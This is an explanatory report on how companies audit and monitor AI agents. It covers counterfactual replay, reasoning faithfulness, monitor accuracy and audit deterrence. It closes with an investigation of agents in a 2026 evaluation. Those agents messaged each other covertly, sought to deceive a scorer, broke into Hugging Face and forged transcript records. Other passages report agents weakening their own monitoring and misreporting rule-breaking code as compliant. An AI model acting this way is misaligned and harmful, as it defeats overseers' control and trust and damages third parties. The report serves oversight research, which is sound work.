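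In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) object to labelling the cause of a failure only from reading a finished transcript, because the reader can't distinguish a cause from something that merely accompanied the failure. They mention an earlier study in which agents often didn't verify their work even in successful runs. An auditor who reads only the failed runs could easily blame them all on missing verification.

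Who&When Pro, a 2026 successor to Who&When, avoids this problem by using failures that researchers created. According to *ReCast* (2026), they inserted one error into each of a set of successful runs and kept only the runs that then failed. The dataset contains 12,326 such runs, each with a known cause of failure. The disadvantage is that the researchers also chose the errors, whereas a real failure may develop from several small misjudgements, none of which would be enough by itself.

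### Rerunning from a saved state

Replay tests a suspected cause by rerunning the agents from a saved point with one thing changed. For invoice 8841, it would work as follows.

1. The company restores the agents and their records to 09:00:46, just before the payment agent reported a failure. It replaces the real bank with a simulated one that has already paid request K1.
2. It changes the report to "Timed out, outcome unknown".
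3. It lets the agents continue and sees whether a second payment follows.
4. It repeats this many times, and runs the same number of repetitions with the original report.

Canale and Soulis used this method to test how well models diagnose failures. They built a simulated back office for an online retailer, where agents issue refunds, cancel orders and record damaged stock. They collected 62 failed runs, with an average of 66 steps, on tasks that the agents had failed at least twice in three attempts. Each of 13 models read every run and proposed one replacement action at one step. The software restored the state before that step, carried out the replacement, and let the original agent continue. It did this five times, and another five times with the agent's original action. The score is the difference between the two success rates:

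effect = (successes with the change ÷ 5) − (successes without it ÷ 5)

The second term is needed because an agent may succeed on a second attempt by luck. When the software restarted runs at a random step and changed nothing, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. The best model's corrections raised the success rate by 51 percentage points and the weakest model's by 32, but statistical tests could not reliably distinguish any two of the 13 models. There were five runs that no model repaired.

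Replay does not always single out one cause. In one run, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries but failed to send him a complete email. When seven models rewrote the email at step 43, all five continuations succeeded, compared with one in five without the change. When two other models made the agent look up an order at step 34, three in five succeeded, compared with none without the change, so either change could have rescued the run. Another model changed a refund at step 42, which reduced the successes from three in five to none. Canale and Soulis therefore say their score measures effective repair, which need not begin at the earliest cause.

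Agreement between reviewers is also a poor substitute for a rerun. In 87% of the runs, GPT-6 Astra chose the step that the other models chose most often. This was the highest rate of any model, but it ranked eighth at repairing the runs.

### What a replay needs

A company can replay a run only if it has saved more than an ordinary trace. It needs the exact text the model received, the source of each message, the model version and settings, and the state of every file and database the agent could use. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which models explicitly corrected a false claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it was presented as text from a user, a tool or memory than when the same claim was presented as their own earlier thought.

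Saved states can also omit something nobody thought to include. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes fail at random, and used a fixed policy instead of a model to choose the actions. Reruns differed from the original in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 states when they failed 20% of the time. The five reruns of each state always agreed with one another, so a company that compared only its reruns would have thought the replay was exact. The saved states left out the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved and restored that position, every rerun matched the original. The final pass or fail was the same throughout, so checking only outcomes would have missed the problem.

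Models also add randomness, because they usually generate each piece of text partly by chance. A company may be able to reproduce the same text if it runs its own model, but may not if it uses a provider's service. Pakhomov and Nijkamp could not get exact replay from the one service they tried. Without exact replay, a company can still compare how often each outcome occurs over many reruns.

External systems are harder to restore. The real bank cannot return to its state at 09:00:46, and a website that an agent consulted may have changed since. The company can give the agent recorded responses, but only to requests it made in the original run. If the payment agent now asks whether K1 went through, the recording contains no answer, so somebody has to build a simulated bank to provide one. The company also has to simulate the accounts clerk, or ask the real clerk, who now knows what happened,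 to answer again.

Sometimes what the company restores determines what the replay measures. If the company removes the timeout from the payment agent's history but leaves the first payment in the bank's records, the agent faces a situation that could not have arisen in the original run. To measure the full effect of the timeout, the company has to restart before it happened or change both records together. Earlier work can also cause a later failure through the files it leaves behind. Pakhomov and Nijkamp report that coding agents repaired 58.9% of faults when they started each repair with correct code, but 36.5% when they inherited code from earlier repairs.

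A company cannot faithfully replay an agent's run once the underlying model is retired, because a rerun on the replacement would be evidence about a different agent. A company that expects a dispute should therefore do its reruns before the model's withdrawal date.

A company can test a single decision when a full replay would cost too much. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a method that keeps all the earlier steps, changes only the text the model sees at one point, and compares samples of the model's next decision. The company could show the payment agent the same timeout 100 times under its current instructions and 100 times under clearer ones, without simulating the bank or the clerk. This would show whether the instructions affect the report, but not whether a better report would have prevented the second payment.

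### Why reruns give a probability

Suppose the company builds the full simulation and runs the task 100 times with the original report and 100 times with the corrected one. The agents pay twice in 90 runs with the original report and 10 with the corrected one, so the false report raises the probability of a double payment by 80 percentage points.

What the finance director wants to know is whether a correct report would have prevented this particular double payment. With the correct report, 10 runs in 100 still end in a double payment. Even if all 10 are among the 90 that go wrong with the false report, the correction prevents the other 80. The probability that it would have prevented the payment on the day is therefore at least

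(90 − 10) ÷ 90 ≈ 89%.

The calculation treats the two observed rates as exact and assumes that the simulated bank and clerk behave like the real ones. The result is strong evidence against the report, but it is still possible that the clerk would have answered "Try again" to either message that day.

*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) applies the same idea more generally, by repeatedly sampling a new action at one step and measuring how the range of outcomes shifts. When two steps have an effect only in combination, it divides the credit between them using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing out a joint result. The paper validates the method only on artificial cases with known answers.

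### Testing the model's stated reasons

A trace may contain the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before it acts or answers. According to *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), this text is faithful to the extent that it matches the process that produced the answer. That process is difficult to interpret directly, so researchers usually look for inconsistencies in the model's behaviour, often through experiments that give the model hints.

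1. The researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
2. They ask again with a hint added, such as a note that a professor favours C.
3. They select the cases in which the answer changes to C.
4. They check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

Suppose a model is told that a professor favours answer C, and it then chooses C. If its written reasoning argues for C on its merits and never mentions the professor, it has probably left out something that influenced the answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested this with six kinds of hint. When the hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. An experiment like this needs many cases and a comparison without the hint, because a model may also change its answer by chance.

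Other researchers alter the reasoning instead of the question. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an early study of Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. If the answer stays the same after all these changes, the model probably did not depend much on the reasoning. Newer models that write out long reasoning tend to be more faithful than those that do not, but several studies found that these newer models still omit influences on their answers.

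An auditor may not have the full reasoning text. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI gives customers only summaries of its models' reasoning, and that Google's programming interface returns a signed code instead of the text. A summary can remove signs of doubt or make the reasoning seem more coherent than it was. The invoice agent's trace might then contain a confident explanation that the model never wrote.

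### Text that is useful without being a full explanation

Some researchers reply that an incomplete account can still help people detect misconduct. If the invoice agent writes that it will skip the telephone check to save time, a reviewer has good reason to investigate, even if the agent had other reasons too. For this purpose, the text only has to reveal the behaviour, a property researchers call monitorability. Faithfulness is stricter, because it requires the text to reflect the computation behind the behaviour.

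The reply is most convincing for difficult tasks, where the model has to work through intermediate steps in writing. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites a study in which monitoring worked better when an added condition shaped the reasoning itself than when a hint mainly affected the final answer. If a model can do the task without writing anything down, its reasoning text may reveal very little.

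Recent results from OpenAI suggest that this is becoming more common. OpenAI announced in its *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September, that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. In the tests described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra performed a range of tasks, and a second model answered questions about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had influenced it. The second model saw only Astra's chain of thought, only its actions and outputs, or both.

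When the second model saw only the chain of thought, it did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of reasoning, mainly because Astra wrote less and more often wrote nothing or almost nothing. The gap narrowed when Astra reasoned at greater length, but persisted in two tests where a change to the task altered Astra's answers and the rationale in its chain of thought seemed independent of the change. When the second model saw only actions and outputs, it did better on Astra than on its predecessor. When it saw both kinds of evidence, it generally did worse on Astra.

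OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade monitors when told to, and based much of its concern on such tests. It released the model partly because other tests showed that Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect security and safety limits. OpenAI tested its own model, but it had little to gain from publishing an unfavourable result.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on mathematics problems that they had to solve without any written reasoning. The 50% time horizon was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, though AISI warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. An empty chain of thought is therefore no evidence that an agent did something simple. AISI also found that up to 80% of reasoning summaries were missing from long simulated cyberattacks, so a customer's trace could look normal even if most of the reasoning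 was missing.

Some safety experts fear that Astra's looped architecture, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly, will encourage other developers to build models whose reasoning people cannot read at all (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI has not fully explained why Astra has more control over its chain of thought, but is fairly confident that the architecture did not cause this.

A reader can also misinterpret useful text. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, used three language models as a jury. They gave the jury code, another model's analysis of the code's security and the correct answer, and the jury classed the analysis as correct, partly correct or incorrect. Its verdict matched the human one 42% of the time, while calling every analysis correct would have matched 53% of the time. In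 one case, the jury unanimously accepted a claim about a memory fault that two human reviewers rejected as technically wrong.

In a second experiment, a monitor distinguished answers that had changed after a hint from those that had not. However, a rule that used only the final answer did equally well, so the experiment did not show that the reasoning text had helped. Li and colleagues also tried seven methods to find a compact internal mechanism for the change, but none succeeded, which leaves open whether the reasoning text was faithful.

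### What an auditor may write

Li and colleagues propose that anyone making a claim about a model's reasoning should name the property claimed and the text examined, and mark each link in the argument as supported, unsupported or assumed. An auditor could apply the same rule to the whole trace.

| Statement about invoice 8841 | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The harness recorded a timeout, then a report that the payment had failed | The trace alone, if intact |
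| The bank paid the invoice twice | The bank's own log |
| The agents made no other duplicate payments | Proof that the records cover every payment |
| The agent's reasoning text described the timeout as a refusal | The original text, not a summary |
| The false report led to the second payment | Reruns with a correct report, or independent evidence about how the clerk decided |
| The agent reported a failure because it misunderstood the timeout | Experiments with different timeout messages and instructions, on the same model and harness |

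An auditor can establish some causes without a rerun. If the bank's software pays every valid request, its documentation and log are enough to show that request K2 produced the second payment. The link between the false report and K2 is less certain because it depends on a person and a language model. The clerk can explain what she understood by "Payment failed" and what she would have done about a timeout, although what she now knows may influence her answer. If she says she would have called the bank, the auditor can write that the false report probably led to the second payment, and note that this assumes how the accounts agent would have responded to a different instruction from her. The auditor should not state the agent's reason for acting until someone has tested it.

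## How much of the record can be reviewed?

An auditor would study invoice 8841 only after someone had noticed the extra £1,860. Many harmful runs leave nothing that a supplier or an accountant would report, so a company has to look for them. The company in the earlier example, whose 1,000 agents make 50,000 runs a day, would need more than 500 people to read every trace. It has to decide which traces people will read, which only software will check, and which will not be reviewed at all.

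### What a random sample can find

Suppose a share p of all runs is harmful, and a reviewer who reads a harmful run recognises it with probability r. Then n randomly chosen reviews find at least one harmful run with probability

1 − (1 − pr)ⁿ.

If one run in 100 is harmful and reviewers recognise every harmful run they read, they need to review about 300 runs for a 95% chance of finding one. At five minutes each, that takes 25 hours. If one run in 100,000 is harmful, they need to review about 300,000 runs, which takes 25,000 hours. If they also recognise only half of the harmful runs they read, they need to review about 600,000.

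A company that reads 500 of its 50,000 daily runs would need 600 days to read 300,000, and by then its agents would have made about 300 harmful runs. Random sampling is therefore good for measuring common faults but very poor for finding rare ones. The formula also uses the same r for all harmful runs. If reviewers never recognise a particular kind of fraud, more reviews won't help them find it.

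The value of r depends partly on what reviewers read. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) reports on an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI of how leading AI developers oversee their coding agents. Agents submit code with their own account of what they did and why, and reviewers tend to accept that account, which may be wrong. In experiments in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), agents could pass programming tests by breaking the rules, and 22% of their reports described rule-breaking code as compliant.

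Reviewers could read the agent's reasoning instead, but many don't have time. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) describes interviews with software practitioners, several of whom skip the reasoning or give up on it because there is too much. Work by several agents is harder still to review because, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out, no single log contains all the reasoning behind a decision, even if each log is readable.

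### Why most alerts are false

Suppose the company has a monitor, in this case a language model, read every trace and flag the suspicious ones. In 20 days its agents make a million runs, of which ten are harmful. The monitor catches 95% of harmful runs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones:

- harmful runs flagged: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- harmless runs flagged: 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

The monitor's error rates are low, but there are 100,000 harmless runs for every harmful one, so only nine or ten of the company's roughly 10,000 alerts are real.

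The monitor is still very useful. Checking 10,000 alerts takes about 830 hours. Reading a random 1% of the runs would take just as long, with only about a one in ten chance of finding any harmful run. But reviewers of the alerts would see about 1,000 false alarms for each real case, and might begin to dismiss alerts without reading them properly. Srikumar and Nguyen cite a burnout rate of 71% among staff in security operations centres, who do similar work. They add that reviewing agents also requires knowledge of the subject. For example, when a monitor flags a bank's agent for a possible compliance violation, the reviewer has to judge whether the agent's decision was defensible or discriminatory.

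For half the alerts to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one harmless run in 100,000. By the rule of three, the company would need about 300,000 harmless runs without a false alarm to be confident of a rate that low. A less sensitive monitor would raise fewer false alarms but miss more harmful runs.

A good monitoring rule can also look useless when harm is rare, because a rule against a one-in-a-million event should produce no real alerts for weeks at a time. The Oxford and SaferAI researchers warn that developers gradually remove rules that have never flagged anything real, according to Help Net Security. A better test is to plant known harmful traces among ordinary ones. If the monitor flags 90 of 100 planted traces, the company has a reasonable estimate of its detection rate for that kind of harm.

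### Choosing what people read

With risk-based sampling, a company reviews a larger share of the runs that could do the most damage. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend this and say that engineering budgets, rather than risk, currently determine what companies monitor. In their example, an agent that summarises meeting notes needs less attention than one that runs compliance checks on loan applications. They also point to network security, where engineers log perhaps one data packet in 1,000. Sampling at that rate works for patterns that involve many packets, but it would miss almost every isolated mistaken payment.

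Suppose 4% of the example company's runs change bank details or make a payment, and eight of the ten harmful runs are among them. The company has time for 10,000 reviews. If it uses 9,000 of them on these 40,000 risky runs, it will read 1.8 harmful runs on average, compared with 0.1 if it chose all 10,000 runs at random. It can use the other 1,000 reviews on a random sample of the remaining runs. This sample will almost certainly miss the two harmful runs there, but it would reveal a common, unexpected fault, such as meeting summaries that disclose salaries in one run out of 100.

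In staged review, a cheap check reads every run and passes suspicious ones to a more careful and expensive check. Suppose a second monitor reads the 10,000 alerts and passes on 90% of the harmful runs and 2% of the harmless ones. People then have about 210 runs to read, of which eight or nine are harmful. Each stage can miss harmful runs, and later stages can't recover them because nobody looks again at runs that an earlier stage cleared.

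| Method, for a million runs with ten harmful | Runs people read | Hours | Harmful runs among them, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 10,000 | 830 | 0.1 |
| Risk-based sample | 10,000 | 830 | 1.8 |
| One monitor | 10,010 | 830 | 9.5 |
| Two monitors in stages | 210 | 17 | 8.6 |

In escalation, a reviewer passes a doubtful case to someone with more knowledge or authority. This saves experts' time, but the inquiry ends if a junior reviewer wrongly closes a case, and an agent may keep running while its case waits for an expert. A company can catch some mistaken closures by having an expert re-read a random sample of the runs that reviewers or monitors cleared.

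### How accurate model-based monitors are

Language models can read far more traces than people can, and investigators used them for this after the Hugging Face break-in. Published tests suggest that models are useful as monitors but that their accuracy depends heavily on the circumstances.

*Reliable Weak-to-Strong Monitoring of LLM Agents* compared monitors on agents that used software tools or operated a computer. Detection fell substantially when agents knew they were being monitored, and giving the monitor more information helped less than the researchers had expected. Performance also depended on how the monitor worked through a long trace. With the best method, a weaker model could monitor a stronger agent, which is encouraging for companies that cannot afford to have their best model read everything. Sending only the flagged cases to people raised the detection rate by 15% at a false-alarm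 rate of 1%, which would still produce about 10,000 false alarms in a million runs.

No single method works best everywhere. *No One Monitor Fits All* tested five models with five monitoring strategies on two types of task. GPT-5 did well when it just read the record and gave a verdict, while a debate-based strategy raised GPT-4o's AUC by 0.31. Weaker models gained less from any of the strategies. The models tested are no longer the latest. AUC is the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen bad run a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. It covers all levels of sensitivity, so a high AUC doesn't guarantee good results at the very low false-alarm rates a large company needs.

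*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) tested staged review on two simulated multi-agent systems. A full audit began only when an earlier check gave a reason for it. Staged review produced the same detection results as auditing everything, with 82% fewer tokens (the units of text by which providers charge) in one system and 86% fewer in the other. Each system had only ten attacks and ten harmless runs, so a method that misses one attack in four could still score perfectly by chance. The harmless runs also contained no legitimate sensitive operations, such as a real change of bank details. In a company where those are common, full audits would start more often and the saving would be smaller.

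In the same experiments, some audit models refused to assess traces that contained harmful content, because their developers had trained them to avoid such material. If the software records a refusal as "nothing found", the worst traces may go unread, so a company should treat a refusal as an alert.

The best-known cost figures are for Anthropic's "constitutional classifiers", which check a model's outputs for policy violations as it produces them. According to Srikumar and Nguyen, these originally added 23% to the computing cost of running the model. Anthropic reduced that to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and a thorough one only on the small share that looked risky. Monitoring an agent's work across hundreds of steps may cost more, but for most companies the larger expense is likely to be people's time. At £30 an hour, the 830 hours of checking in the example would cost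 about £25,000 every 20 days.

### Errors shared by monitor and agent

A monitor helps only if it catches the agent's mistakes, and it may make the same ones. For example, hidden instructions in an invoice could mislead both. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) argues that text which misleads an agent will tend to mislead an auditor built on the same family of models. It also cites evidence that models prefer their own family's phrasing, which makes them poor judges of work by related models.

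Suppose the agent and the monitor each miss one in ten sets of hidden instructions. If their errors are independent, both fail in 1% of cases (0.1 × 0.1), but if they always fail on the same cases, both fail in 10% and the monitor adds nothing. *Who Audits Whom* recommends using a monitor model from a different vendor and, in an analytical example, assumes that its errors are nearly independent of the agent's. However, models from different companies may well share errors because they learn from much of the same text. The jury of three language models unanimously accepted a false claim about a memory fault, which is a reason to be wary of relying on agreement between models.

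Simple rules are useful because they fail for different reasons than a model does. A program that compares every payment with the invoice, the purchase order and the delivery record does not interpret text, so hidden instructions cannot influence it. A rule against paying the same invoice twice needs no judgement. But a rule covers only the faults its author thought of, so the company still needs a model or a person to look for other faults.

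Monitors also go out of date. Help Net Security reports that when a developer introduces a new model, the monitor may still apply standards that suited the old one. The planted traces should therefore include some from the new model.

### Gans and Holden's model of auditing

Audits could also prevent harm if agents behave better when someone may check their work. The economists Joshua Gans and Richard Holden study this in *When does randomized oversight align AI agents that can conceal?*, an October 2026 working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research. Nordqvist (2026) summarises their model in *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase*. In the model, a provider sets an agent's objective, including penalties, and decides when to inspect what the agent did. The agent does whatever best serves that objective. It can follow the rules or break them, and if it breaks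 them, it can spend effort making the violation harder to detect.

More auditing then leads some agents to stop breaking the rules because the expected penalty is too high, but it gives those that continue more to gain from hiding what they did. If audits find fewer violations, there may be fewer to find, or the remaining ones may be better hidden.

An invented example, much simpler than Gans and Holden's model, shows how this works. A violation earns an agent 10 points, and an audit that finds evidence of it costs 100. If the agent spends effort on concealment, an audit finds the evidence only 20% of the time. Concealment costs agent A 12 points and agent B only 5. With an audit rate of q, the agents can expect:

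- 0 points for obeying the rules;
- 10 − 100q for breaking them openly;
- 10 − (cost of concealment) − 20q for breaking them and hiding it.

| Audit rate | Agent A: open / hidden | Agent B: open / hidden | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 / −3 | 5 / 4 | Both break the rules openly |
| 20% | −10 / −6 | −10 / 1 | A obeys; B breaks the rules and hides it |

Suppose each agent makes 100 runs. At the lower rate, auditors inspect ten runs and find ten violations. At the higher rate, they inspect 40 runs, 20 of them agent B's, and find evidence of violations in about four. They would conclude that 10% of runs break the rules, when the true figure is 50%. The extra audits prevented half the violations but made the audit results a much less reliable measure of the remaining violations.

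If the company keeps a log that agents cannot alter, and an audit then finds evidence of 80% of hidden violations, agent B would lose an average of 11 points by hiding a violation at the 20% audit rate. Both agents would obey the rules at any audit rate above 10%, or above 1% if the penalty were 1,000 points. But if agent B could erase all the evidence, it would gain 5 points from each hidden violation, regardless of the penalty or audit rate.

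Nordqvist reports that Gans and Holden find that infrequent random audits can deter every type of agent in their model if the evidence survives attempts to hide it, the agent can't learn before acting which actions auditors will inspect, and the provider can set strong enough penalties. Gans and Holden also consider rewarding agents for stopping or for disclosing a problem. When a task is unsolvable and an agent gets credit only for completing it, the agent may do better by trying something unauthorised than by giving up, if that credit is all it can lose.

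*Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) reaches a related conclusion with a separate model of the July 2026 incident. In that model, the more credible a check is, the stronger the agents' incentive to tamper with any evidence they can reach. The paper favours honeytokens, pieces of false data that no legitimate task needs, so any use of them is a sign of trouble. Honeytokens may also make agents more cautious if the agents know they might exist.

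There is little evidence yet that real agents respond to audits as these models assume. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, a warning that someone would review the work deterred only one of the models registered for the study, while an explicit rule against cheating worked in all of them. So a company should state its rules clearly before it relies on deterrence. A company that buys its agents usually cannot set penalties in their training, but it can still control where the logs are kept, and durable logs are worth having even if they don't deter the agents.

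Keeping agents from knowing which runs will be audited also matters for measurement. *Blindfold* (Zhu, Zuo and Sun, 2026) studies audits that inspect a random share of actions to estimate how often an agent breaks the rules. In a simulation where the agent knew which runs the auditor had chosen, it attempted a violation in 79.2% of runs, but the audit's estimate was zero.

They then ran GPT-4.1 mini through 4,000 tasks, with hostile instructions to behave differently when it could see an audit. The audit put the violation rate at no more than 19.0%, but the true rate was 20.5%. When the agent couldn't see the audits, the true rate never exceeded the calculated limit. The gap was small, the model is old, and it was following planted instructions rather than evading audits of its own accord. Still, the experiment shows that a valid statistical method can give false assurance when an agent can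 see the audits.

Auditing a larger share of runs doesn't restore the guarantee. A company can instead wait until actions are complete, when the agent can no longer change them, and then choose which to audit. Zhu and colleagues recommend this wherever a later check can measure the same thing. An audit after the fact cannot stop a payment, so the company still needs controls that act beforehand.

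### What organisations say they review

Most public information about current practice comes from AI developers themselves, and outsiders have verified little of it. OpenAI says a model monitors about 99.9% of its internal coding agents' traffic and that review follows about 30 minutes later, while Anthropic has a layered system in which people read roughly 30 summaries a week, according to Help Net Security. At both companies, review happened after the session ended, so a warning could arrive after staff had accepted the agent's code.

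The 99.9% figure measures coverage, not how much misconduct the monitor detects, and it applies only to coding agents. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report on the Hugging Face incident that its monitoring of models' reasoning had historically concentrated on internal coding rather than research workloads. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were part of a research evaluation.

OpenAI has since extended this monitoring to training and evaluation, and aims to cover every workload in which a model can use tools. Its goal is to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of a monitor identifying the activity, so the target does not count any delay between the agent's action and its detection. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also developing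 a way to stop an evaluation automatically if nobody answers. These are stated goals and rules, not measured response times.

OpenAI claims that its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but a test on a known attack measures only detection, not how often the monitor raises false alarms on ordinary runs. An alert also helps only if staff respond correctly. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, a security tool raised an alert about the agents' activity. Staff traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that the run could continue.

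Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes two cases, disclosed in October, in which agents doing ordinary engineering work weakened the monitoring of systems they were working on. In one, the monitor kept recording its findings, but no one received an alert. OpenAI gave neither case its highest severity level, the only one that pages the security team immediately, and its software did not stop either run automatically. The company also found several cases in which a monitored agent had started new work without monitoring. It plans to require evidence of adequate monitoring for each category of work and to automatically stop any work that does not meet this requirement.

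Other developers have announced similar measures. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had expanded its transcript monitoring and introduced classifiers that block suspected escape attempts or unexpected internet use as they happen, according to MINT Research's *Agents and AI Security* (2026). Srikumar and Nguyen report that Google DeepMind has published a plan for monitoring its internal agents and expects to need increasingly costly measures.

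Organisations that merely use agents have published much less about what they review. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a study of a computational biology laboratory, distinguishes auditing after the event, monitoring during the work, and "steering", which means setting an agent's task, permissions and working conditions before it starts. It finds all three necessary. Steering may demand the least work from a company with few reviewers, because they don't need to check an agent's changes to bank details if it cannot make any.

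## What could investigators establish about the Hugging Face attack?

The Hugging Face attack left far more records than people could read, and some were false. OpenAI let three outside researchers examine them: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings and how far they trust them. Their work shows what a capable team can and can't learn from agents' records in a few weeks.

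### The attack in brief

From 7 July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym tasks. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves success. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but on 8 July some of them, mostly those with impossible tasks, began leaving each other messages in the shared package service. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board.

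Within hours, agents had worked out how to calculate the flags. They held back from submitting them because they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag not obtained in the intended way. Instead, they spent days looking for ways to deceive that scorer. OpenAI had not switched on such a check, so the investigators think the calculated flags would have passed.

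That search led them to Hugging Face, where they hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs. On 10 July an agent posted working Hugging Face credentials that it had found online. Early the next morning, the same agent got a Hugging Face server to disclose files, and by the afternoon another agent was running commands on the company's servers. About 700 agents took part. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 of the server processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. The investigators could not determine why a large share of the agents stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

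### What the investigators had to work with

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits between late July and mid-August. Their two main sources were a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts. The message board had 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files that agents had split up to send. Reassembled, the entries came to about 6,000 files and 63,000 other messages. The transcripts contained the agents' full reasoning text, not the summaries that customers get. The investigators also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers.

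The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems and had to ask for any further data. They also could not run the unreleased research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol was behind the other 5%. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model after the incident, and said its own researchers had no access to it either. As a result, nobody could rerun the same agents under different conditions to test why they acted as they did. For example, nobody could tell them that no scorer would read their transcripts, and then see whether they still attacked Hugging Face.

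The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the action times with the time and computing power available. The investigators therefore estimated them from steps where an agent saw the real time, for instance in a web server's reply. If an agent saw 10:00 at step 200 and 10:20 at step 300, they would date step 250 to 10:10, even if one slow step had taken most of those 20 minutes.

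To test this method, they hid about 139,000 known times, one at a time, and estimated each from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. The test makes the method look more accurate than it is, because known times tend to cluster, so a hidden one usually has others close by. The estimates are good enough to follow the attack hour by hour, but not to tell which of two agents acted first within the same minute.

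OpenAI's timeline provides a partial check on the account by Wijk and colleagues. It dates the posting of the credentials to 09:41 on 10 July and the first command on a Hugging Face server to 16:07 on 11 July (both UTC). Wijk and colleagues give these times as "around 9:40" and "around 16:00". The two accounts are not fully independent, because Wijk and colleagues relied on OpenAI's and Hugging Face's timelines for some technical details of the attack.

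The two accounts give different start times for the message board, but both are probably right. OpenAI puts the first entry at 16:01 on 8 July and seems to have counted from the first folder. The investigators put the first message at about 23:00. The agent that started the board had discovered that it could create folders there about seven hours before it used a folder's name to ask for help.

### How they measured what was missing

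OpenAI selected the first transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. By the end of their first visit, the investigators had about 285 transcripts but could not tell how much relevant activity was missing from them. On their second visit, they checked this by drawing 100 random messages from the message board, excluding files, and looking for each author's transcript. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators found the matching transcript for only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

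OpenAI then ran a simpler and broader search for ExploitGym transcripts that contained the board's address and the prefix agents gave their messages. It returned 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. On their third visit they drew another 100 messages and had an AI agent search for the exact action that had written each one. It found the action for 93 messages. For about six more it could identify the agent but not the action, and for one it found no author. (The published breakdown adds up to 101, a slip too small to matter.)

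Some actions were missing because the transcripts broke off early. Others were missing because the agent's environment had reset, which wiped the latest part of the transcript and returned the agent's memory to an earlier state. In its reasoning text, one agent described finding messages of its own that it had no memory of sending.

The investigators estimate from these results that their agents wrote well over 95% of the messages on the board, and that the transcripts capture a bit over 90% of the board's activity. With a sample of 100, 93 successes are compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 86% to 97%.

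The estimate also covers only one message board. Agents left messages in other parts of the package service and shared some files through outside websites. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages sent through the service. The investigators found this figure plausible but did not examine it closely.

A random sample would also miss any messages that were deleted before OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held the board. The investigators found only failed attempts to delete messages, and saw little reason for agents to want to delete them. But they had no transcripts from 19 July, so they could not check that day.

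Despite these gaps, the test helped the investigation a great deal. OpenAI had not meant the message board to exist, but it gave investigators a second record of the agents' activity. Comparing the two records showed that the first set of transcripts held less than a third of the relevant material. An organisation that searches its logs for signs of a known incident, without a second record to check the results against, could easily mistake a similar fraction for the whole.

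### False records in the transcripts

Because the agents expected a scorer to read their transcripts, many looked for ways to alter them. At least 20% expressed a clear interest in doing so, or about half under a looser definition. They succeeded to some extent in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. At first they could only add false text to the output of a command that had really run, but from 11 July they could also make a transcript show one command when they had run another. In one such case, an agent appears to run a command that prints "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST".

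All the cases Wijk and colleagues found were small tests of this sort, and easy to recognise once someone looked at them. They found no agent that had falsified a long series of actions or faked a complete solution to its task. The count of 96 is probably too low, because the automated search missed several cases, including one by the agent that had founded the board. An earlier search for deception had found none of the false tool records.

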